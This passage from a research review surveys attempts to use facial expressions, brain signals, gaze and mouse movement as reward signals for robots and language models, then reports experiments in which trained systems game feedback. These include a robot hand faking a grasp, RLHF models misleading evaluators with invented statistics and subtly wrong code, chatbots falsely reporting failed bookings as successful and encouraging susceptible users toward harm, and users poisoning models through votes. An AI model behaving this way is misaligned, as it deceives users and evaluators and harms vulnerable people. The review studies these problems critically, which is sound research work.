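People did no better with the recipe conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 exchanges without sound and judged 56% correctly, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Since 14 of the 20 exchanges contained no mistake, a rater who always answered "no mistake" would have scored 70%. Janssens and colleagues conclude that users often notice a robot's mistake without showing it.

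They acknowledge that the experiment may have discouraged visible reactions. Users had a button for reporting the robot's mistakes, probably expected some, and suffered no consequences from them. The robot also never responded to their expressions, so they had little reason to keep making them.

Earlier studies reported more success, but Janssens and colleagues note that those studies took their labels from outside observers or counted every scripted fault as a mistake. Observers can only label reactions they can see, so if a user notices a mistake but keeps a straight face, the observers record no reaction, and a decoder that also detects none is scored as correct.

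Neither the model nor the raters had sound, which might have helped. Janssens and colleagues cite a study by Axelsson and Skantze in which people listened to a robot presenting paintings. Tone of voice, facial expressions and short responses such as "mm-hm" were among the best signs of negative feedback. Other work they cite suggests that what people say to a faulty robot depends heavily on the situation, so a decoder that relies on words may not transfer to a new task. None of the three training studies above used voices.

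Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *"Why the face?"*, studied bystanders instead of users. They showed people 30 short videos, ten with human errors, ten with robot errors and ten with no errors. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, and a model reconstructed the whole face from the images. A decoder using the neckband data distinguished reactions to errors from neutral viewing with 65.8% accuracy for people not in its training data. The best decoder that used facial movements from an ordinary front-facing camera reached 60.6%. About 58% of the frames were neutral, so always answering "no error" would have done almost as well as the front-facing camera.

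The kind of error probably affects the expression too. A bystander may laugh when a robot falls over playing football, but someone who needs the robot's help may not find its failure funny. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 people asked a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies, to help them find items. An operator near the cart appeared only to be supervising but was controlling it, and made it give incomplete instructions, respond late, point to the wrong drawer or fail to understand. The participants did not know that failures would occur. The dataset contains 214 trials with facial movements, head position, speech transcripts and participants' own reports of how they felt.

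Participants in Batra and colleagues' study mostly reported confusion, annoyance and frustration after failures, and surprise, relief and confidence after successes. As failures continued, confusion became less common and frustration more common. If faces follow these feelings, a decoder trained to recognise a puzzled look may miss the third or fourth failure, when the user is no longer puzzled. A decoder that treats surprise as a sign of error would also penalise some successes. Because participants reported these emotions themselves, the findings do not show how well a decoder could recognise them from the recordings.

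### How closely faces follow feelings

Psychologists have long debated whether each emotion has its own facial expression. On the basic emotion view, people scowl when angry and smile when happy often enough for others to infer the feeling from the face. On the rival view, expressions depend on the situation, so an angry person may scowl, widen her eyes or laugh, and someone who scowls may only be concentrating.

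*Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* cites several researchers who argue that the link between emotions and expressions is moderate at best and sometimes absent. The same facial movements can also express more than one emotion or intention. If so, a single expression is weak evidence of what someone feels. The article suggests, however, that consumers' spontaneous reactions may be more informative than those in artificial laboratory tasks.

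In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker who sees a driver reverse into his motorcycle. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions. The expressions were acted rather than spontaneous, but actors have good reason to make an emotion recognisable.

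Happiness may be among the easier emotions to detect. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of research on a tutoring program, notes that facial recognition software agreed with students' own reports of their emotions 84% of the time for happiness but only 7% for surprise.

Users may smile for reasons other than approval of the system. Jaques and colleagues saw viewers smile at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. They also cite evidence that people often smile when frustrated. In the taxi study, smiles were common but did not reliably follow either good or bad events. Nods tended to follow good events, and lowered eyebrows tended to follow bad ones.

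People also control which emotions they show. A participant may smile at a poor drawing out of politeness to the researcher who made the program. Social norms about which emotions to show and to whom, which psychologists call display rules, differ between cultures. If someone has learned not to show annoyance to strangers, a decoder could mistake their reserve for indifference. Cultures may also differ in which part of the face matters most. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* cites research in which East Asian participants, unlike Western ones, associated the intensity of an emotion with distinctive eye movements. A decoder that relies mainly on the mouth might underestimate some people's reactions.

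More recordings will not cancel these errors if viewers share them, as when everyone finds a talking robot funny. Frowns of concentration could cause a similar bias. The sketching model learned to avoid causing them, which may be reasonable when drawing a cartoon cat, but an assistant trained the same way might avoid useful answers that take effort to understand.

### Fitting the decoder to one person

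If the developer fits a decoder to one person and one task, expressions don't need to mean the same thing in everyone. If the tenant purses her lips whenever she is about to reject a draft, the developer can train the decoder to predict rejections from pursed lips without a theory of what pursed lips mean. Cui and colleagues' decoder predicts events without first naming an emotion, and they expect versions trained on particular users or tasks to work better.

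Parreira and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained a decoder on 5% of a participant's data and tested it on the rest, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.8% for people whose data wasn't used in training. But they drew the 5% at random from the same session as the test data. The neckband recorded 12 frames a second, so some test clips were recorded moments apart from training clips, with the participant in nearly the same position and watching the same video. The decoder may have relied on these similarities instead of the reaction to an error. A stricter test would train it on one day and test it on another, with different errors.

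Training a personal decoder also requires enough examples labeled with the person's opinion, so she has to rate drafts or press buttons before her effortless reactions become usable. She may have to do so again as her reactions change. In the sketching study, viewers' expressions tended to become sadder as they saw more sketches. Fitting the decoder to one person doesn't help when she notices a mistake but shows no reaction, as happened in many of the conversations that Janssens and colleagues recorded.

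### Paid annotators and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts the use of such decoders at work. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction and amusement among these emotions. Part of its justification for the ban is that expressions vary between cultures, situations and individuals, and that these systems have limited reliability.

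A company that filmed paid annotators in the EU and used their expressions as approval signals would probably break this rule. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets "workplace" to include virtual workspaces and some self-employed people, so hiring annotators as freelancers who work from home may not avoid the ban. Getting their consent would not avoid it either, because the Act makes no exception for consent. Ratings, comparisons and written comments remain allowed, because the Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices.

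Under the Act, software that only detects a smile does not infer an emotion, but it does if the developer uses the smile to conclude that the annotator is pleased. A developer could argue that a decoder like Cui and colleagues' predicts a reward and not an emotion, though a regulator might reply that the reward stands for the annotator's satisfaction. The Act's exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research would probably cover a university experiment but not routine commercial annotation.

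The workplace ban does not apply to customers using a product at home, but the Act classes emotion recognition there as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to tell people about it. Customers who know that the assistant monitors their faces may start to perform for it, as the museum visitors did.

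## Laboratory studies of brain signals, gaze and mouse movement

Someone who keeps a straight face when a robot makes a mistake may still react in ways that a camera misses. Her brain responds to the unexpected event within about half a second. If she is reading an answer on a screen, her eyes may skip the rest, or she may stop scrolling. Researchers have tried to use all these reactions as approval signals, mostly with robots and driving simulators, and more recently with language models.

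### Two ways of recording the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp through electrodes in a cap. The voltages come from large groups of brain cells active at the same moment. They are often only a few millionths of a volt, so blinks and muscle movements can obscure them. But an EEG system can sample them a thousand times a second, so it shows precisely when a response happened.

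Researchers usually look for a change in voltage that follows an event after a consistent delay. The best-known example is the P3, a positive peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected. An error-related potential occurs when a person perceives an error, such as a robot reaching for the wrong object. People produce it involuntarily, so it takes no effort and should be harder to fake than a smile.

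Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen. A headband shines infrared light into the forehead and detects how much comes back, which depends on how much oxygen the blood carries. Changes in the signal show which parts of the front of the brain are more active. fNIRS is less disrupted by movement than EEG and locates activity more precisely. But blood flow takes about five to seven seconds to respond, so reactions to two events a second apart blur together.

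### From a recording to a reward

At Korea University, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned EEG into a reward for a robot arm. Their software keeps only the slow waves in the recording, between 1 and 20 cycles a second, and cuts out a two-second window around the moment when the person sees what the robot did. A decoder then estimates p, the probability that the window contains an error-related potential. The robot's action earns

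reward = 1 − p

An action with p = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.2, and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.9. Training multiplies this reward by a weight and adds it to an ordinary task reward, which here rewarded success and penalized collisions.

A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), changed the formula to 0.5 − p, so that the reward is zero when p is 0.5 and negative when an error is more likely than not. If every episode lasts equally long, both formulas favour the same behaviour, because they differ by 0.5 at every step. But if success ends the episode, both can reward stalling. An arm that waves about harmlessly, with p = 0.2, receives 0.8 per step under the original formula and 0.3 under the new one until it completes the task.

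### Robots trained on replayed EEG

In the Korea University study, Kim and colleagues replayed EEG recordings from an existing dataset while a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a real robot that sometimes did unexpected things. The decoder identified errors with 70% to 90% accuracy for most of the 12, but did barely better than chance for some.

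In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the EEG reward and never with the task reward alone. It succeeded 54% of the time with a handmade reward that also scored its path. Kim and colleagues call the EEG result comparable to the one with the handmade reward.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's movements. The 12 people had reacted to a different robot, before the simulated arm had moved. The original paper describes a buffer that supplied "time-aligned" windows, and the follow-up describes streaming the windows in sequence, but neither gives a rule for matching windows to simulated steps. Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, does not give one either. Using a separate two-second window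 for each of the 150,000 training steps would require 83 hours of recordings per person, so the researchers probably reused windows or scored only some of the steps.

If the order of the recordings did not depend on what the arm did, the reward contained no information about its actions. Suppose a decoder outputs 1 for a good action and 0 for an error, and is right 75% of the time. With a live viewer, good actions would receive an average reward of 0.75 and errors 0.25. With unrelated recordings, both would receive the same average reward. Alternatively, a program may have labeled each simulated step as an error or not and chosen a recording from a matching trial. The reward would then contain information about the arm's actions, but that information would come from the program, and the EEG would only add noise. In either case, the arm would not have learned what people thought of its movements.

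A useful control, which neither paper reports, would be to shuffle the recordings and train again. If the improvement remained, it could not have come from the reactions. Kim and colleagues found that robots generally performed better with better decoders, which suggests that the recordings were not completely irrelevant, but the same would happen if a program had chosen the recordings.

The researchers also scored the trained arm without human judges, using success, collisions and closeness to a preset expert path. They suggest that EEG feedback teaches the arm to stay as far from obstacles as people prefer, but they didn't ask anyone how far that was.

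In the follow-up, the arm trained for 250,000 steps, and the researchers varied the weight on the EEG reward.

| Weight on EEG | Success rate (± standard deviation) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The best weight raised the success rate by 0.15, but the results varied widely, and the paper does not state how many training runs each average covers. If each average came from five runs, its standard error would be between 0.14 and 0.20, and the improvement could easily be due to chance. The improvement would be more convincing if there were five runs for each of the 12 people. Picking the best of five weights after seeing the results also makes the method look better than it is.

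Kim and colleagues suggest that the heaviest weight made the arm too cautious, since the arm collided least often at that weight. But the collision counts have standard deviations of 9 to 16, so the difference is weak evidence of caution. In the original study, the heaviest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas and training lengths, and a developer could not safely take a weight from either.

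### Robots trained on blood-oxygen recordings

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University avoided the matching problem by storing what the agent did alongside each recording. Twenty-five people wore an fNIRS headband while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the game *Flappy Bird*. When people were watching, the agent began each episode well and started to fail at a random point. When the robot arm failed, it either moved smoothly to the wrong place or jerked about and dropped or threw its block.

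*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 21 of these people to train a simulated robot on the block task. Its decoders had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 at distinguishing optimal from non-optimal behaviour, and 0.47 to 0.50 at distinguishing three grades of behaviour. The F1 score combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases that it detects. A perfect decoder scores 1, and guessing gives about 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three.

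The robot learned partly from its own attempts and partly from the stored ones, and the researchers compared several ways of adding the decoder's output. One was to change the reward. Another was to change the Q-value, the learner's estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from an action. With the classifiers, the adjustment was

new value = (old value + c · μ) · β

where c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical value for the class it predicts, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose that optimal actions typically have a Q-value of 8 and other actions 2. With β = 1, an action with a Q-value of 5 rises to 10.6 if the decoder is 70% confident that it was optimal, and only to 6.4 if it is 70% confident that it was not.

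Using the brain data to change the rewards made no visible difference compared with learning from the same stored attempts without brain data. Using them to change the Q-values produced a consistent gain, probably because Q-values affect the robot's choice of action most directly. A third method, which changed how often training revisited each attempt, helped a little. The brain data helped most at the beginning of training and brought no improvement once the robot succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

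Santaniello and colleagues (2026) describe the null result for rewards as consistent with the Korea University work. In the Korean study, however, adding EEG to the reward appeared to raise the success rate from zero to 39%. The Tufts robot used a learning algorithm already known to do well on its task, which may have left less room for improvement. It is also possible that something other than EEG caused the Korean improvement.

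To check that their own gain came from the decoder's output, the researchers deliberately flipped some of its classifications. As they flipped more, the benefit of changing the Q-values shrank towards zero. This rules out the possibility that any change to the Q-values, even a random one, would have helped.

### Labels that record the action instead of the opinion

The decoders learned from labels that a program assigned according to how well the agent was acting, so the test does not show that the useful information was the participants' approval. Santaniello and colleagues assume that people judge the robot by the standard of a near-optimal policy, but acknowledge that the labels may not reflect a participant's true judgement.

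Suppose a participant dislikes the arm passing close to a glass, but the shortest route to the block goes past one. The program labels the movement optimal. If she is annoyed, the decoder learns to associate her brain's response with good behaviour. Adding data from more people who share her dislike would strengthen the mistake.

Even a perfect decoder could then only recover a score that the program had already calculated. Having that score helps researchers find out whether a signal exists, because they need something to compare it with. But people's reactions would be most valuable as training data where no program can score the behaviour, and the experiment doesn't cover those cases. The researchers could have asked participants to rate each episode after watching it, or included movements that were efficient but unpleasant to watch.

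The labels may also have reached the robot more directly. The researchers trained their decoders on data from all the available participants, then used them on recordings from the same dataset. A decoder can partly memorise its training examples. If many of the recordings that guided the robot were also in the decoder's training data, some of its output would just reproduce the program's labels, and flipping that output would reduce the gain, as it did. Training the decoder on some participants and the robot on others would remove this doubt.

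### Surprise and disapproval

In the Tufts experiments, a program at least labelled the agent's behaviour. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) left out that step and treated a strong brain response as bad in itself. The researchers recorded EEG from people driving in virtual reality. They recruited 32 people but excluded 12 because of motion sickness or too little engagement. In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked without warning, and the researchers measured the P3 after each braking.

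They then trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether the response would be strong or weak. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used the predicted probability of a strong response as a penalty for a simulated self-driving car. The car could therefore train without anyone wearing a cap, just as a language model can train on a reward model without an annotator reading every draft.

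In the braking scenario, the car trained with this penalty scored 79 out of 100 on a measure that combines distance completed with avoidance of collisions. A car trained with the same algorithm but without the penalty scored 16, and one trained with a reward model fitted to 2,000 pairwise comparisons scored 66. On a left-turn task the scores were 57, 45 and 49, in the same order. Each figure averages five training runs, and in the braking scenario the standard deviations for the two best methods were above 30, so it is unclear whether the brain signal did better than the comparisons. The comparisons also came from only three people.

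These results are the strongest evidence in this group that a brain response can help an agent learn, but we can learn little about approval from them because the participants were reacting to another car's braking, not to the way a computer was driving. The P3 was also much larger when participants had to brake themselves than when a computer handled the pedals, which suggests that it reflected the demands of the situation. The researchers chose to count such situations against the policy, which makes sense when the surprise is a car stopping ahead.

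The same choice could do harm in other settings. Zhuang and colleagues cite research showing that surprising events can produce a P3-like response even when they are irrelevant to the task. A car that learns to avoid surprising its passengers may avoid a street with a brass band as well as one with erratic drivers. Training an email assistant this way could penalize it for an unexpectedly good phrase.

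### Brain signals and gaze while reading

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied the idea to language models by inferring preferences from EEG recorded while people read text, without pressing buttons or giving ratings. A decoder can score each text from the reader's EEG, and two texts with different scores form a pair for direct preference optimisation. Harada and Oseki report that this feedback performed about as well as explicit human feedback on a task in which the model had to write text with a particular sentiment.

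Sentiment is a convenient test because researchers can check whether a sentence is positive or negative. But readers can recognise a sentiment without sharing it. Someone who hated a film still knows that "a delightful film from start to finish" is positive. A decoder that detects recognition of positive words would do well on this task but might be useless for choosing between two equally polite emails, where only the reader's own preference matters.

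Eye movements have a longer history in language research, since they show which words a reader dwells on or skips. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues that added gaze to reward models. Lopez-Cardona's group also built a dataset by using laboratory eye trackers to record people reading chatbot answers. According to Zhuang and colleagues, a neural network can approximate eye-tracking features, so they don't have to be measured.

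Predicted gaze removes the need for an eye tracker, but unlike recorded gaze, it cannot contain information about whether a particular reader approves of a text. A network that calculates gaze from the text alone predicts the same gaze for two users with opposite opinions of an email. Any benefit must come from what the network has learned about how people read in general, such as which words they usually find important.

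### Mouse movement and scrolling

Chang and colleagues recorded gaze and mouse movement with ordinary equipment, partly because few users give explicit ratings. Online workers chose a topic they wanted to learn about and asked language models at least three questions about it. A program tracked their mouse and used their webcam to estimate where on the screen they were looking, about ten times a second. The researchers excluded unreliable workers, which left 59. In one version of the task, workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, which produced 695 comparisons.

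A reward model given only the question and the answers predicted these choices 55% of the time. The answers came from capable models and usually contained no obvious faults, so the text gave little indication of which one a worker would prefer. Adding features of the workers' gaze and mouse movement raised the accuracy to 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

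The 64% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples they later used to test the model. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. They also do not report a test on workers whose data was not used in training.

Mouse movement was more useful than gaze, especially with long answers. This is partly because long answers did not fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse there and scroll, and the mouse then followed their reading closely. With short answers, workers didn't need to scroll, the mouse was a poor guide to where they were looking, and the model relied more on gaze. The mouse signal therefore partly measures how far someone had to scroll to keep reading, and a different page layout could change or remove it.

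The researchers next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models by direct preference optimisation. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the eight models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
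| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictor did not produce the best models. Leaving gaze out nearly tripled the gain, from 0.12 to 0.35. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so this difference is probably real, but the other sources are hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues suggest that the version with both signals learned errors in the gaze data.

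The last row is odd because using the workers' actual choices gave a smaller gain than using predictions of those choices that were 63% accurate. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which gave more weight to confident predictions, whereas the actual choices had no confidence scores. If so, the experiment does not show that mouse movement is a better source of preferences than asking people. A fairer comparison would also have collected the workers' confidence.

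Two human workers also rated each pair of answers, though only for one language model and 30 prompts. They scored the model trained on preferences from gaze and mouse together higher in 37% of cases and lower in 15%, with ties in the rest. They scored the model trained on preferences from text only higher in 25% and lower in 32%.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time, which makes users' behaviour harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues used gaze and mouse movement to predict workers' ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5, but their model explained only about 5% of the variation. The model did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 63% accuracy. It seems possible to tell from behaviour which of two answers someone liked more without being able to tell whether they liked either.

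Attention can also signal confusion or worry. A tenant may reread an email to her landlord because it is well written or because she can't work out what it says. The workers were reading out of curiosity about a topic, so reading further usually meant interest, but someone checking a contract would spend the most time on the clause that worried her. Chang and colleagues also found that workers read the left answer faster than the right one, so a system that treated reading time as approval would need to correct for position.

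### Which errors more data can fix

Some of these faults behave like noise and others like bias. The email assistant from earlier sections shows the difference.

| Fault | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | The decoder misses the tenant's reaction to a wrong name | Yes, if its mistakes are independent |
| Differences between people | A decoder fitted to other people misreads her | Mainly if the data come from her |
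| Delay | Her reaction to one sentence counts against the next | Partly, if the order of the sentences varies |
| Attention mistaken for approval | She rereads a confusing sentence | No |
| Surprise mistaken for disapproval | She did not expect such a good opening | No |

A weak signal does more damage when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of good actions. If half of a robot's actions are errors, 80% of the decoder's alarms are correct. If the robot improves until only one action in 20 is an error, that share falls to 17%, because there are more good actions to misread. A robot that stopped at every alarm would then hardly ever finish its work. Training on the signal can still succeed, since errors still receive lower rewards than good actions on average, but it takes many more examples.

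Repeating a measurement also works less well with brain signals than with ratings. An annotator can judge the same pair of emails twice, but brain responses of this kind tend to be larger for rare and unexpected events, so they will probably weaken as someone sees the same mistake repeatedly. Similarly, a robot that fails constantly may provoke weaker responses than one that fails occasionally, and a decoder could then underestimate how badly it performs.

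The fNIRS recordings differed greatly between people. When participants watched the robot arm, the two-class decoder scored 0.72 on people whose data it had trained on and 0.54 on new people, where guessing gives 0.50. In the other conditions it scored between 0.44 and 0.53 on new people. Santaniello and colleagues then calibrated the decoder with 20% of the new person's data, which raised the score for the watched robot only to 0.57. EEG may transfer better, since the Korea University decoders mostly reached 70% to 90% on people left out of their training data, but the studies used different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

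The higher score on familiar people may be inflated, as with the personal decoders in the neckband study. The fNIRS windows overlapped by several seconds, and the researchers do not report keeping neighbouring windows together when they split the data into training and test sets.

Delay matters most when mistakes are brief. In the Tufts experiment, once an agent began to fail, it kept failing until the episode ended, so a signal that lagged by several seconds usually still arrived while the agent was doing badly. If a robot knocked over a cup and then moved correctly, the late signal could lower the reward for the correct movements. Santaniello and colleagues (2026) say that their four-second windows avoid this problem instead of solving it, and call for future decoders to account for the delay.

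EEG is fast enough to avoid most of the lag, but decoding it requires knowing when the event happened. In an experiment with a robot, a computer records when the robot moves. A spoken answer has no single moment to record, because the listener may begin to disagree halfway through a sentence or only after thinking about it. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) tests whether decoders of mental workload and agreement developed in controlled tasks also work in conversation with an AI system. It identifies this timing problem as a major difficulty, along with finding reliable labels for what the listener thought.

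### Loss of privacy

An error-related potential is involuntary, unlike a press of a thumbs-down button. Brain recordings may also reveal more than approval. Researchers use fNIRS to measure mental workload and attention, so an employer who collected fNIRS data to train an assistant could also find out which employees were struggling or bored.

Mouse tracking reveals less but is much easier to do secretly, since it requires no cap, headband or camera. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. They obtained the workers' consent, stored no video and removed identifiers before releasing the data. Removing identifiers may not keep workers anonymous if the way someone reads or moves a mouse is distinctive, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether workers could be identified from the data.

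### Training against a live signal

None of the robot, driving or language-model studies above trained a policy at length against a live bodily signal. The Korea University and Tufts groups used old recordings. Chang and colleagues trained their language models on a single pass through stored predictions. Cui and colleagues ran a short live taxi test using facial expressions. Zhuang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents learned from real-time EEG, but mainly in simple settings such as navigation games.

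Recording time is one obstacle, because a million training steps with two seconds of EEG each would require someone to watch for 23 days without a break. A model that predicts the signal removes this limit, as it did for the self-driving car, but the policy then learns from predicted responses instead of real ones. It may find situations in which the model predicts a calm response but a real passenger would be alarmed. The driving scores can't show whether this happened, because they measure collisions and distance, not brain responses. To check, the researchers would have to put people in the simulator with the trained car and record their EEG again.

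## Experiments in which feedback is gamed

Most studies of bodily signals stopped before a policy could learn to exploit the signal. Other researchers have trained systems on people's approval, or on a stand-in for it, and then compared that approval with an independent measure of quality.

An early, accidental case occurred in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to have a grip. The evaluators saw a flat image and couldn't judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth visible. Long arguments and computer programs are harder to check because an evaluator can't just look at them from another angle.

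### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard training makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used tasks with known answers, so they could tell when an evaluator was wrong.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

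The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

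| Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. When the reward was learned from judgements of arguments, the evaluators' verdicts became less accurate than random guessing. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase in approval of wrong answers.

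The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model's answers. On programming they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Errors increased for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up. The increase was least certain for programming (p = 0.049), where there were only ten evaluators.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and a wrong program could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.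 The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58%, but its error was easier to find.

Giving evaluators more time may not be enough to keep them from being misled. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, but the people whose judgements of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the resulting policy still misled evaluators. However, the reward model may have added errors of its own, and more time to check the final answers might still have helped.

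When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, the models got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can do this for a program with a thorough set of tests, but they have no comparable check for whether an email is tactful. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but in this experiment it did little better than guessing.

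Both models had 7 billion parameters and are now far behind the best systems, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) tested more recent systems and found that they were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that a current model could defend a wrong answer more convincingly than the models in Wen and colleagues' study. But persuading someone to donate is different from convincing a paid evaluator that a wrong answer is right, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how often evaluators would miss mistakes.

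### Chatbots that treat susceptible users differently

Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a model can learn to use it, whereas it usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of direct preference optimisation that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer, and repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training several times.

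In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, much as the assistant in Lang and colleagues' theory hides error messages. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft, and gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to give in.

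Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so the researchers then made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information for susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but Williams and colleagues report the same result without those hints.

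A simple example shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone. The gain is only two percentage points, but other users' approval doesn't fall, so the feedback doesn't discourage treating the groups differently. The behavior is also easy to miss, because a developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

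Williams and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to mix in public safety-training data, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbots' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that a harmful chatbot had become safer. The tests had often failed to detect the harmful behaviour even without the safety data.

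The other defence used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter eliminated it. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to recognise as harmful. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline conversations to encourage users.

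The researchers found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. It is plausible that some do, since Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to sycophantic advice about their own conflicts.

### One user's votes

People can also game feedback to change what a model tells others. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with an ordinary user account, who can only prompt the model and vote on its answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a falsehood, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. If the developer later trains on users' votes, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask an ordinary question.

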